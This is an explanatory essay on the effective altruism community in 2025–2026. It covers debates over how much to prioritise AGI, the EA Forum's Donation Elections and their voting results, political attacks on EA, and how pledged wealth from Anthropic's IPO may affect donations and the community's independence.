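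MacAskill replied that EA is supposed to ask whether it is doing the most good, not just a lot of good. If some causes are ten times better than others, a movement that sticks with the wrong ones loses most of what it could have achieved. He expected more change in the next two decades than in the last two centuries, so it would be surprising if earlier priorities stayed right throughout. He gave the example of environmentalists who still oppose nuclear power. This is a good argument for reconsidering priorities, but it doesn't show that malaria nets will turn out to be a low priority.

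Zdgroff would be concerned if more than 50% to 60% of the discussion were about AI, and was wary of putting AGI at the centre at the expense of other causes. MacAskill's proposed half is just within that limit. Rose was keen on the post but warned that people could easily misread it as saying that EA is only for those who focus on AGI.

People's decisions about where to spend their time may squeeze other causes more than anyone's plan does. In 2026 a commenter who works outside AI wrote that their values hadn't changed but they got less out of the community than in 2022. Someone with time for two conferences a year will learn more at a global health conference than at one where most people work on AI and can't help them. Many people who work outside AI agree that it is the most important issue of the time, but they have PhDs and jobs in other fields, often because they followed EA advice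 from ten years ago, and do not intend to start again.

### What "principles-first" means

MacAskill supported the principles-first policy but worried that people were using it as cover for the "same old cause-areas we always had". He argued that someone who really follows the principles should expect to change causes when the evidence changes. He compared EA to Y Combinator, a start-up programme that accepts companies from any industry. Roughly 90% of the companies it has accepted recently have been AI companies, because that is where it expects the money to be.

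David Reinstein didn't see why putting principles first would tie anyone to existing causes, and asked for a prominent example. Nobody in the thread gave one, although another user had also sometimes felt that "principles first" had come to mean the classic causes. Zdgroff thought having many causes helps promote the principles, because it shows that people can share them and still disagree.

MacAskill's complaint is not very convincing as a description of CEA's policy. Robinson had said openly that AI safety got more attention than any other cause, and had named the governance of a world with AGI as a reason for keeping the movement general. The two men wanted much the same thing in principle, but MacAskill had a point about the details. CEA's introductory course spent three weeks on the principles, with examples from global health and animals, and three on longtermism, AI risk and the importance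 of this century. "Less common causes" shared the final weeks with other topics, which left them well short of 30% of the course.

In 2022 the grantmaker Claire Zabel had advised people who recruit for work on existential risk to talk less about EA. Zabel now agreed with MacAskill that this had gone too far, but disputed his impression that much of the intellectual core had abandoned the movement. Zabel wrote that most of these people still hold EA values and work on AI for EA reasons, but no longer think that promoting EA is the best way to act on those values.

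### Reardon's project and the crowded AI job market

Reardon returned to the subject in *Effective Altruism Will Be Great Again* (2026). He looked back to 2022, when EA had large groups at top universities and its rise seemed unstoppable. He announced a project to revive in-person EA communities and said he was looking for a co-founder.

In the comments he accepted that the people who run CEA and 80,000 Hours had mostly lost interest in views that don't put AI first. But they still invited speakers on other causes and supported groups that discuss them, and he meant to build on that. One commenter listed several things an EA group could be, including a professional network, something like a church, and a social club for people with a common interest. Reardon liked the last two and had already thought of an event with a reading followed by a sermon or a debate.

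The same commenter assumed that the average student who discovers EA today should work on something related to AI. Another strongly disagreed, arguing that so many people were already trying to get into AI safety that one more would add very little. They thought the path from a nuclear war or pandemic to the fall of civilisation was much better supported than the path from language models. They also argued that working on AI safety makes sense only for people who are moderately pessimistic, because those who think catastrophe is unlikely have better things to do, and those who think it is nearly certain might as well improve the lives of people alive now.

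The first commenter replied that they had meant AI work broadly, including policy and biological risks. They added that a philosophy student would be wise to study AI just to get an academic job, whatever the student thought of EA. The commenter's view overlaps with MacAskill's, since he too thought the shortage was outside ordinary safety research. But people can compete fiercely for a few jobs in a field that badly needs more work. If so, the useful thing may be to start an organisation that can hire them.

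### The political attacks of autumn 2026

MacAskill's prediction that EA would be controversial whatever it did was soon tested. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported on 15 September that leading voices in the Trump administration had made effective altruism a target that week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had recently resigned from Anthropic and set off new calls for AI reform. David Sacks, an investor and ally of the president, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

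Gold (2026) revealed in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was also running a pro-AI meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Curi and Caputo (2026) described in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* how Trump's allies had moved on within days to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom they presented as the face of AI "doomerism". Amodei was an important figure in EA's early days but now denies any link, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

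In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) quoted critics who called the attacks on effective altruism a distraction from growing public concern about AI. But writers on the left also criticised the movement. Futrelle (2026), in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thought its faults went far beyond doomerism. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it because it gave them a justification for hoarding wealth.

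EA has critics on both sides, so MacAskill seems right that careful branding could no longer make it widely liked. It is less clear that further controversy would do little harm. Robinson warned in 2024 that a shared name spreads damage from one cause to another, and people who campaign for chickens now share a label with people a US administration treats as opponents. If half of EA's public debate were about AGI, the movement would presumably be an even easier target.

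### Whether any organisation changed course

No organisation is known to have changed its strategy because of MacAskill's post. 80,000 Hours had made its decision seven months earlier, and CEA kept its policy. In a memo for the same leaders' meeting, Koehler argued that 80,000 Hours should keep teaching EA ideas and encouraging people to join the community.

The post influenced the Forum's agenda to some extent. Tremlett replied the day it appeared, asking how the site could host more discussion of how to govern a world with AGI, since the next year's events had not yet been decided. One suggestion was to get people on AI fellowships to post their research. Tremlett had once offered to talk to such a group about writing for the Forum. The talk hadn't happened, but Tremlett promised to try again.

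About a dozen other posts had linked to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* by the end of 2025. One was the Rethink Priorities post, and Kevin Xia's answer under it led to the front-page debate week on AGI and animals. MacAskill's proposal therefore plausibly influenced the debate week, although Xia might well have raised the subject anyway.

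## The Donation Election: readers vote on where money goes

MacAskill wanted readers to rethink where the movement's money and people should go. Each winter from 2023 to 2025, the Forum also held a Donation Election, in which users paid into a small shared fund and voted on which charities should receive the money.

### The giving season

The election was part of the giving season, a series of themed weeks in November and December, when many people make their yearly donations. In 2025 the season opened with Funding Strategy Week. Tremlett (2025), in *Giving Season 2025 Announcement*, suggested questions such as whether the current funders distort which causes the community favours. Then came Marginal Funding Week, two weeks of voting, and a week of posts about why people donate. For the rest of the year, users could leave a heart on a banner after making their donations.

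The posts in Marginal Funding Week can be very specific about what extra money would buy. *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024) gives examples. The Shrimp Welfare Project could buy a stunner for $55,000, which would make the deaths of at least 120 million shrimps a year more humane. Rethink Priorities could study the health burden of fungal diseases for $50,000, or survey Americans' attitudes to AI sentience for $60,000. In 2023, 19 organisations wrote such posts. In 2024, 46 did, after the Forum team required organisations to post or comment that week in order to stand in the election.

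### Who could stand and who could vote

Candidates in 2025 also had to be registered charities in the UK or the US, or have such a charity as their fiscal sponsor. The team grouped them by cause in *Meet the Candidates* (2025), but all of them competed against each other. A commenter on *Giving Season 2024 Announcement* (2024) had called the restriction to two countries "completely arbitrary". The team explained that Effective Ventures had to pass the money on, and that its staff had limited time for the legal and financial work. The rules were still looser than in 2023, when only programmes listed by Giving What We Can were eligible.

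Voters needed an account that existed before 24 October, when Tremlett announced the season, so nobody could open new ones to get extra votes. They didn't have to donate, and donors got no extra voting power. *Donation Election Fund* lists the rewards offered instead. Anyone who gave more than $50 could have a bad drawing of an animal of their choice, and if the fund passed $15,000, users would choose the topic of a debate week.

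CEA matched the first $5,000 in donations. The announcement said the match would probably run out quickly whatever any one person did, so giving $20 would probably add only $20 to the fund, not the $40 that a match can lead donors to expect. It suggested treating the match as a sign that CEA took the fund seriously.

Users could rank as many candidates as they liked and change their ranking until voting closed. A running count on the front page showed which were ahead. *Donation Election 2025* (2025) explicitly allowed tactical voting, so someone whose favourite was safely in the top three could put the fourth-placed candidate first to help it overtake the third. Users could be banned for voting from two accounts or for organising a block of votes by anything other than rational persuasion. The team said it would watch for large groups voting for their own organisations, but encouraged people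 to write posts supporting a favourite and share the election on social media. It also kept the exact closing time secret so that nobody could swing the result at the last minute.

In 2025, an employee of Animal Charity Evaluators openly ranked the organisation first, partly because they worked there. They also donated a significant part of their salary to it. The rules did not forbid voting for one's employer, but an organisation with 30 enthusiastic employees could have had a large effect on such a small election.

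### How the count works

In ranked-choice voting, each ballot first counts for the voter's top choice. The candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and each of its ballots moves to that voter's next choice. This repeats until three candidates remain, and they share the fund in proportion to their final votes.

In a hypothetical election, 20 people vote on five charities, one each for hens, malaria nets, AI policy, research and shrimp. Both shrimp supporters rank research second. Three of the four AI policy supporters also rank research second, and the fourth ranks nets second.

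| Charity | First choices | After shrimps drop out | After AI policy drops out | Share of a $10,000 fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hens | 6 | 6 | 6 | $3,000 |
| Nets | 5 | 5 | 6 | $3,000 |
| AI policy | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Research | 3 | 5 | 8 | $4,000 |
| Shrimps | 2 | – | – | – |

The research charity starts in fourth place but gets the most money because supporters of other charities find it acceptable. A compromise candidate still needs enough first choices to survive the early rounds. If two of the three research supporters had ranked the shrimp charity first, the research charity would have been eliminated immediately, even if all 19 other voters had ranked it second.

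That is roughly what a commenter called Jonathan B disliked about the system, and he asked Tremlett not to use it. At another commenter's suggestion, he recounted the 2024 ballots by comparing each pair of charities across all the rankings. The same three charities came out on top, but the Shrimp Welfare Project narrowly beat every other candidate, whereas the official count had put Rethink Priorities first. According to *2024 Donation Election Results*, the EA Animal Welfare Fund would have won if the official count had continued until one charity was left. So each of the three would have come first under some reasonable method. The money would have been split in much the same way, since Jonathan B's method gave each of them about a third.

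### The results

The 2023 election used points instead of rankings. Voters spread points across as many charities as they liked, and the lowest-scoring charity dropped out in each round.

| Year | Voters | Fund, including CEA's match | Winners | Share to the animal winners | Best-placed AI safety candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 341 | $34,856 | Rethink Priorities; Charity Entrepreneurship's incubated charities; EA Animal Welfare Fund | 31% | Long-Term Future Fund, fourth |
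| 2024 | 485 | $25,599 | Rethink Priorities; EA Animal Welfare Fund; Shrimp Welfare Project | 63% | PauseAI US, in the top six |
| 2025 | 314 | $15,213 | EA Animal Welfare Fund; Shrimp Welfare Project; Against Malaria Foundation | 72% | None in the top three |

The fund shrank every year. Without the match, 44 donors gave about $10,200 in 2025, compared with almost $30,000 from users in 2023. The 341 voters in 2023 were about 8% of the Forum's active users that November, and were probably more committed than the rest.

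The cause labels are a bit rough. Rethink Priorities studies animals, global health and AI, and Charity Entrepreneurship also starts animal charities. But no organisation that works mainly on AI safety has ever won a share of the fund.

### Why AI charities lost

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants mainly for AI safety, had keen supporters. It came second on initial points, with 10%, although only 28% of voters gave it any, compared with 41% for Rethink Priorities. As other charities were eliminated, their supporters' points went mostly to candidates with broader appeal, and the fund was the last to be eliminated.

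Something similar happened to PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. In 2024 it was the first choice of 43 people, more than either Rethink Priorities (32) or the Shrimp Welfare Project (36). But only 166 voters ranked it at all, while each of the winners appeared on about 250 ballots. Of the 44 people who ranked every charity, 10 put PauseAI US last, twice as many as for any other candidate. One commenter took this as some evidence that a surprisingly large minority thinks PauseAI US does harm. People who rank all 38 charities are not typical voters, but comments during the election also ranged from calling the group's work pivotal to calling it net negative.

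Rethink Priorities benefited because few voters objected to it. Just before the final elimination in 2024, the three eventual winners were almost level. When the Against Malaria Foundation was eliminated, 27 of its ballots went to Rethink Priorities and 21 to the two winning animal charities combined, which gave Rethink Priorities 37% of the fund. About a quarter of voters had ranked none of the three winners, so their ballots had no effect on the final split.

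Sharing the fund among only three charities also exaggerates the differences in support between causes. The initial points from 2023 are the best guide to what voters wanted. Animal charities got 30%, organisations that work across causes 30%, risk reduction 22% and global health 18%. Charities working on AI and other risks received none of the money despite their share of the points.

### Voters, surveys and large funders

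The results look odd next to the 2024 EA Survey, in which AI was a more common top priority than animal welfare. They look even odder next to the movement's spending in 2025. Moore estimates that only about a tenth of it went to animals.

Thinking on the margin explains much of the difference. Suppose a voter agrees with the survey's average answer and wants animals to get 24% of EA's roughly $2 billion a year. Animals now get about $200 million and would need about $370 million more to reach that share. This voter should give all of a $15,000 fund to animals, even though they want most of the movement's money to go to other causes. Longtermist causes already receive close to what respondents wanted for them.

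In 2023, some voters who worked on existential risk said they voted for animals or global health because they thought those causes needed money more and their own field needed people more. One AI risk worker also wanted to show that animal welfare had a central place in the movement. Voters had a more specific reason to support animals in 2024, because Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, had stopped funding work on shrimps, insects and wild animals. This left established charities with funding gaps.

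Voters may not have compared funding gaps closely. In 2025 the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation tied for second place. The Shrimp Welfare Project expected existing donors to cover its core plans, though it thought it could use $5 million to $10 million for more ambitious projects. The Against Malaria Foundation was $462 million short after large partners, including the Global Fund, cut their support. But a charity with a smaller gap can still make better use of the next dollar, and many Forum users believe shrimp work helps an extraordinary number of animals for its cost.

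Some of the pattern may also reflect who chose to vote. The vote began about six weeks after the October 2024 debate week, in which users had strongly favoured animals over global health. Staff and supporters of animal charities had the same reasons to take part in both. One 2024 voter was sad to find the election like a popularity contest, with people backing familiar names and their own cause's "team". Though a longtermist, this voter tried to support interesting new work in other areas, such as a project to reduce crime.

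### Whether a crowd chooses better

David Manheim, a donor to the 2025 fund, wrote on Effective Ventures' (2025) donation page that greater democratisation of EA donations was "really valuable". Another donor, Zachary Brown, expected the vote to choose about as well as he would and hoped a bigger fund would encourage more posts. In a comment on Tremlett's announcement, he also mentioned Condorcet's jury theorem as a reason to expect the crowd to do better.

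The theorem is about groups choosing between a right and a wrong answer. If 101 people decide independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will almost always be wrong.

Forum voters fit the theorem poorly. They read the same posts and can watch the running count, so their mistakes are likely to be similar. Two people who disagree about how much a shrimp matters may not be answering the same question. The vote can still combine what many people know about different charities, but it is weak evidence that the winners are the best charities.

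### What the election moved

The prizes are tiny compared with the winners' budgets. The EA Animal Welfare Fund won $6,694 in 2025, less than 0.1% of the more than $10 million it had raised that year, according to a job advertisement quoted on the Forum's *Effective giving* page. The Shrimp Welfare Project's 2024 prize would have covered about a seventh of the cost of one stunner. *Where did you donate this year?* (Tremlett, 2025) invited users to report their giving, and one reported donating just under $120,000, almost eight times the entire 2025 Donation Election fund.

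The team cared more about indirect effects. Sarah Cheng estimated that charities in the 2024 election had raised $74,000 to $85,000 because the Forum gave them a platform, excluding the election fund itself. She lacked key data on some of the leading charities, including Rethink Priorities and the EA Animal Welfare Fund, so Tremlett expected the estimate to be much too low. By October 2025 the team estimated $130,000 to $150,000 for organisations that had posted during the season. Such estimates depend heavily on which donations one credits to the Forum. For 2023, a colleague's model had produced estimates from $23,500 to $1.24 million.

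Even the later figure doesn't measure how much extra good the season did, because the donors might have given the same money elsewhere. One commenter guessed that they would mostly have made worse donations rather than fewer. Suppose the season moved $150,000 from charities that do 0.8 units of good per dollar to charities that do one. The gain is 30,000 units. The 2023 season cost CEA $30,000 to $35,000, mostly in staff time, and Tremlett thought 2024 had cost about the same or slightly less. CEA could have achieved as much by donating $30,000 to the better charities. If the other charities did only 0.5 units per dollar, the gain would be 75,000 units and the season would be clearly worthwhile.

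In 2023, 110 voters said the season had changed their donation priorities, 94 of them a bit and 16 noticeably or totally, while 184 said it had not. Those who reported a change tended to favour the eventual winners. One voter decided to donate to Rethink Priorities after reading the posts, and recommended climate charities to friends outside the movement. The answers came from people interested enough to vote, and nobody checked what most of them went on to donate. Still, the result is better than one would expect from the size of the fund.

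In 2024 the team added the running count and a public thread for explanations because it wanted more discussion of the choices. The thread received 112 comments. But across the whole Forum, comments and quick takes averaged about 60 a day during that giving season, down from 87 the year before.

The Forum did not hold a Donation Election in 2026. Tremlett, posting as tobytrem, said this would leave more room for "important conversations" about funding and promised to give the reasons later. The plan still included Marginal Funding Week and a debate week, and Funding Strategy Week returned in late November. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written for that week, Chen (2026) asked what would happen to AI safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value, since the wealth of many of the field's large donors depends on AI.

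## Anthropic's wealth and the debate over when to give

Many of the donors in Chen's question about falling AI shares hold stock in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and went public in November 2026. Its founders and staff have promised to give away shares worth far more than effective altruists have ever had available to spend. In the winter before the company went public, Forum users argued about how this should affect their own donations.

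### Anthropic's ties to effective altruism

Some of the ties are older than the company. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, now the chief science officer, shared a car to a fellowship event when they were doctoral students. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Kaplan recalls that they spent the ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

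A Forum post reproduced on Longterm Wiki lists many more ties between Anthropic and effective altruism. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Many early and senior employees called themselves effective altruists or had worked for EA organisations. Three of the movement's largest funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. At the time of the post, Zachary Robinson was both chief executive of CEA, the charity that owns the Forum, and a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can in theory exercise significant control over the company.

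One Forum user did not object to Amodei distancing himself from EA, but thought it was dishonest to suggest there were no strong ties and that it looked bad to be evasive about things anyone could check.

### What the company and its staff have promised

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, *Anthropic prices initial public offering*, 2026). It sold 1.127 billion shares in all (Anthropic, closing announcement, 2026). The sale and a private placement together raised about $119.5 billion and implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026).

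Anthropic, its staff and its founders have all promised donations. Canelakes (2026) reviewed the terms of each promise in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The table shows the press estimates she quotes, recalculated at the 23 November closing price of $87.64.

| Source | Rough value | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | 5% of the company's shares; no timetable for grants |
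| Shares pledged by staff | $21 billion | Most staff can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for staff pledges | $49 billion | Three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, one for newer staff |
| Pledge by the seven founders to give away 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Not legally binding; shares locked up for as long as a year |

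The first three add up to $144 billion, about 70 times what Moore estimates EA donors and funders moved in 2025. The total had fallen by $12 billion in the four days before that, only because the share price dropped. The founders' pledge has grown just as quickly, from about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation to nearly $80 billion by October, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

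None of this is earmarked for EA causes. In November Anthropic promised $50 million to a fund for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups that help the homeless and a firefighters' toy programme. Effective altruists usually rank ordinary local charities like these well below malaria nets. Still, if even 3% of the $144 billion went to EA causes, they would get over $4 billion, or twice the movement's total for 2025.

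### Kaufman's case for giving early

Jeff Kaufman directs SecureBio Detection, which works to detect new pandemics early, and usually gives away half of his income. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025), he considered drawing on his savings to give more. At the time, in December 2025, the median date for Anthropic's listing on a prediction market was June 2027, and there was talk of a $300 billion valuation. Because so many of Anthropic's early staff were effective altruists, Kaufman thought the additional donations could total billions of dollars.

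He imagined a charity that would get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all this year or split it evenly between the two years. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's budget by 9% if given this year, but by only 1% if given next year.

That matters because a charity's best projects usually get funded first, so each extra dollar tends to do less good. Suppose every doubling of this charity's budget adds 100 units of good in that year. The second $100,000 then adds 12.6 units if the donor gives it now. Its effect next year depends on how much everyone else gives.

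| Other donors' gifts next year | Second $100,000 given now | Second $100,000 given next year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 12.6 units | 1.4 units |
| $2 million | 12.6 units | 7.0 units |
| $1 million (no change) | 12.6 units | 13.8 units |
| $500,000 | 12.6 units | 26.3 units |

If Kaufman's $10 million arrives, the early gift does about nine times as much good as a later one. If funding stays the same, the donor loses very little by giving early. If those are the only two possibilities, giving early is the better bet as long as the chance of the $10 million is above about 10%. In the bottom row, which is more worrying, the alternative to a tenfold increase is that funding halves, and the chance of the increase has to be above 55% for giving early to be the better bet.

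Kaufman's second reason doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. He had learned from running a programme that growth takes time, so money that helps an organisation prepare for a larger budget is especially valuable. Suppose a charity can at most triple its spending in a year. With $1.1 million this year it can use $3.3 million next year, and with $1.2 million it can use $3.6 million. The extra $100,000 this year lets it use another $300,000 from other donors next year.

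He regretted missing a similar chance to give more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

An older Forum post, *Giving later*, argued for nearly the opposite, suggesting that the best place for a donation might be a fund that invests the money and spends it strategically in the future. Such a fund can earn a return and wait for better information. But in Kaufman's example, the $100,000 would have to grow about ninefold in a year to do as much good as it would now, and no ordinary investment does that. Waiting makes more sense for someone who doesn't expect a surge in funding for the causes they support.

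One commenter made the better objection that the largest funders could also see this money coming. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and GiveWell can move spending from years when a dollar does less to years when it does more. If they had done this properly, small donors would have no gap between years left to exploit. The commenter accepted that the funders' forecasts might have been wrong, but would have been surprised if they were completely off.

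The large funders have since done some of this. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion and mentioned "considerably more future funding for this kind of work" in its announcement. Alexander Berger said the organization wanted to spend faster in response to these trends. So the case for giving early was probably stronger when Kaufman made it in December 2025 than it is a year later. There is still a case for it, because most Anthropic staff still can't give much and the big funders don't support every good project.

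### Late money and broken promises

Kaufman acknowledged that he could be wrong if Anthropic failed, the listing took years, or the staff wanted to fund different things. The first two concerns look weaker now, since the company listed seven months before the market's median date, at five times the valuation he had mentioned. But because of the lock-up, much of the money won't start to move until around spring 2027, close to that median date.

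Effective altruists had tried to access this money sooner. In 2025, Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested that employees who couldn't sell their shares should swap them with outside donors who had cash and wanted a stake in Anthropic. The employees could then donate immediately, while the outside donors waited for the shares to be sold. Anthropic was not very interested at the time and was arranging something different.

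Other commenters doubted that people would keep their promises. One expected "moderate-heavy disappointment", having seen surprisingly few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall. The commenter thought that most people who become rich find reasons to keep money they had meant to donate. In another thread, someone assumed that employees would give away half of their wealth, and a sceptic called this ten times too high. The sceptic recalled that even people who take well-paid jobs in order to donate typically give about 5% of their income. The sceptic also suspected that senior staff, who own most of the shares, are more selfish than average.

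The size of the staff pledges is some evidence against this. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme, and the match gives them a strong reason to. Many also expect AI to transform the world soon, which is a reason to give quickly. But a lot of the money may go into donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction now and choose the charities later, with no legal deadline. In April 2026, one Forum user pointed out that Americans already had $326 billion in such accounts, and that over a third of them made no grants in a given year.

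A fall in AI shares is the other danger. One commenter on Kaufman's post put the chance that the industry is in a bubble at about 95%, but noted that founders and early employees would still have billions if Anthropic fell to $100 billion. That is true of the founders, but charities that had hired in expectation of much more money could still be in serious trouble. When the April post treated the listing as near certain, an Anthropic employee replied that nobody outside the core of the company's finance team could know. Another reader remembered that in 2022 people had quit their jobs to start AI safety organisations with money that vanished a few months later, and advised against career decisions that are hard to reverse. Kaufman's advice is much safer for donors than for charities, because a donor who gives early and turns out to be wrong has still funded something useful.

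### Which causes would benefit

Kaufman's argument applies only to causes that the new donors will support. According to one reply to his post, research into the inner workings of AI models would probably get a lot of money soon. Animal welfare might get some, so it could be a good time to fund risky new animal charities that would be ready when the money came. But campaigns to pause AI development would probably get little, because the donors' wealth depends on that development. Someone who mainly wants a pause is therefore in the third row of the table, where there is no hurry to give.

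It is less clear when to give to global health. Another commenter thought that recent cuts to US and European aid mattered more to that decision than anything Anthropic's staff might do, because the cuts had immediately left very good programmes short of money. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influenced many of these donors, called the new wealth "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, expected "quite a bit" of new support for animals.

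If most of the money goes to AI safety, other causes could still gain indirectly. Suppose Anthropic donors start covering $200 million a year of the catastrophic risk projects that Coefficient Giving funds. Coefficient Giving could then move that $200 million to malaria or farmed animals. Its staff and donors would make that decision, and they might look for more AI projects instead.

### Whether charities can use the money

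The April 2026 post argued that AI safety had too few people who could decide what to fund. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave out over $140 million in 2025 with three grant investigators, and perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide did serious evaluations of AI safety grants. When the team tripled in size, its grants rose from $40 million to $140 million a year, and the team judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. This suggests that good projects had gone unfunded for lack of people to evaluate them. But a funder's opinion of its own grants is not strong evidence, and it would be much harder to maintain that quality if grants rose to several billion dollars a year.

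One commenter wanted to recruit part-time volunteers to share the work, as Wikipedia does. Others thought donors should use existing funds such as EA Funds, whose staff already seemed overworked.

Some charities are preparing for growth. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, offers phones for about $15 to recipients who don't have one. In 2026 it raised investment to build a supply chain for many more phones. If it had waited for the donations to arrive, a shortage of cheap phones could have delayed the transfers. This is the kind of preparation Kaufman had in mind, though Pollard doesn't link it to Kaufman's post.

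### From one dominant funder to many

Until now, Coefficient Giving has had by far the most influence over what gets funded. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, most of it from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, provides over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety through Coefficient Giving, including about 80% of the budgets of many groups in the field.

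When a funder that large changes its mind, whole areas of work can lose their support. By early 2025, Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds can suffer, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, including LessWrong. As a private foundation, it also can't pay for political campaigns. Coefficient Giving has asked for more independent donors, and estimates that the AI safety projects it recommends to them do two to five times as much good per dollar as those that only just qualify for Good Ventures' funding. Berger said in July that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in future.

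Thousands of Anthropic employees would be less likely than one couple to drop the same cause at the same time. They might disagree about animals, politics or digital minds, and if one of them rejected a project, its organizers could ask another. But they would all become poorer at once if Anthropic's shares collapsed. They also have similar jobs and a similar financial interest in how the world treats AI companies, so their views on that subject may be less independent than one would expect from so many people.

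### Jenn's unfinished conversation

Shortly after Kaufman's post, a user called Jenn asked what so much money would do to the community. In 2022, the last time effective altruists had expected to be rich, some began to worry that people were faking an interest in the right causes to get grants. Jenn quoted a post about online groups that swapped tips for getting through the application process. The money soon disappeared, and Jenn thought the community had never finished working out how abundant funding affects people who are used to trusting each other.

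Jenn also quoted a later complaint by the blogger Ozy that parts of the movement were too fond of travel, adventure and famous people. Ozy accepted that good charities may need to pay well, but wanted effective altruists to remember that their dollars are "denominated in lives". Jenn worried that these habits had persisted while money was scarce and would get much worse when it returned.

A follow-up, *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, dealt with the charities' side. If every charity pitches to Anthropic's staff directly, each gains a little, but the staff are overwhelmed with requests. Charities may also be tempted to stretch the truth. The follow-up argued that Anthropic's employees deserve honesty and respect like anyone else, and that high trust has benefits, such as allowing grantees to be unusually frank with their funders.

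In February 2026, Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving published suggestions for organisations, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. By then, the movement's professionals were planning around a question that had started as a private discussion about one person's December donations.

### The charge that EA is too close to Anthropic

On the day trading began, the magazine AI Frontiers published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, in which Williams (2026) argued that humanists should take the lead because effective altruists are entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. Torres (2026) had gone further in September, in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and the coming billions a reason to worry.

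Forum users had been making the charge in more detail for some time. One described a loop in which effective altruists decided that AI safety was a top priority, and some of them joined AI companies and became rich. In this account, they now donate to EA organisations, including some meant to evaluate and oversee those companies. Another user feared that effective altruists would go easy on Anthropic and be especially hard on its rival OpenAI, or would tilt their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour.

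A commenter replying to Jenn worried less about a student who fakes an interest in EA for a free trip than about honest people who gradually stop saying certain things. A writer might not defend a pause in AI development for fear of annoying future donors, and a grantmaker might not recommend pause campaigns even to clients with no stake in AI. Suppose a grantmaker advises an Anthropic employee and a retired teacher, who each have $1 million. If the employee funds a research project that the teacher would otherwise have funded, the teacher can give that money to a pause campaign instead. The employee would then have helped the campaign indirectly, and might object.

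Another commenter was shocked that people had mainly discussed when to donate, and thought the problem was also social. They said effective altruists and AI company staff share houses and go to the same parties, where people talk more often about an exciting new paper than about fear. The commenter admitted feeling happier when their own investments rose by 3% than when they heard that dangerous AI was further away.

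Some Forum users disputed that effective altruism is a single movement that could be compromised. When one user asked why effective altruists weren't publicly shaming AI researchers every day, another pointed out that this would make no sense to someone who works on global health and doubts that AI is dangerous. That is a fair answer to Torres but a weaker one to Williams, because the people who want to restrain AI are the ones most likely to need Anthropic's money.

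The user who wrote the April post agreed that the new money would probably go overwhelmingly to technical research. The user proposed that individual donors stop giving to AI safety research, which would soon have plenty of money, and fund political advocacy instead. Anthropic has funded some advocacy itself, giving $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But a long pause, unlike safeguards, might be incompatible with the company's business.

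Criticism of Anthropic is easy to find on the Forum. One long post argued that the company has no clear procedure for deciding to stop building larger models, that its governance is weak, and that it had put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. So Williams's title overstates the case if it means that nobody in the movement will oppose the company. Ordinary users have little to lose by criticising it. Organisations that hope for donations face more pressure to stay quiet, but the effects would mostly be unwritten posts and unrecommended grants, which are very hard to count.

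### Who discloses their holdings

Some prominent people do disclose a financial interest. According to a spokesperson, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They have not named the nonprofit. The commenter who replied to Jenn noted that this may just pass the conflict of interest on to the nonprofit.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He had expected readers of one Forum post to assume she owned a lot of Anthropic shares. After commenters raised the issue, he edited the post to say so and to mention her OpenAI shares. He declined to give the amount because he didn't think readers needed it, and he asked them not to infer his opinion of Anthropic's decisions from his marriage.

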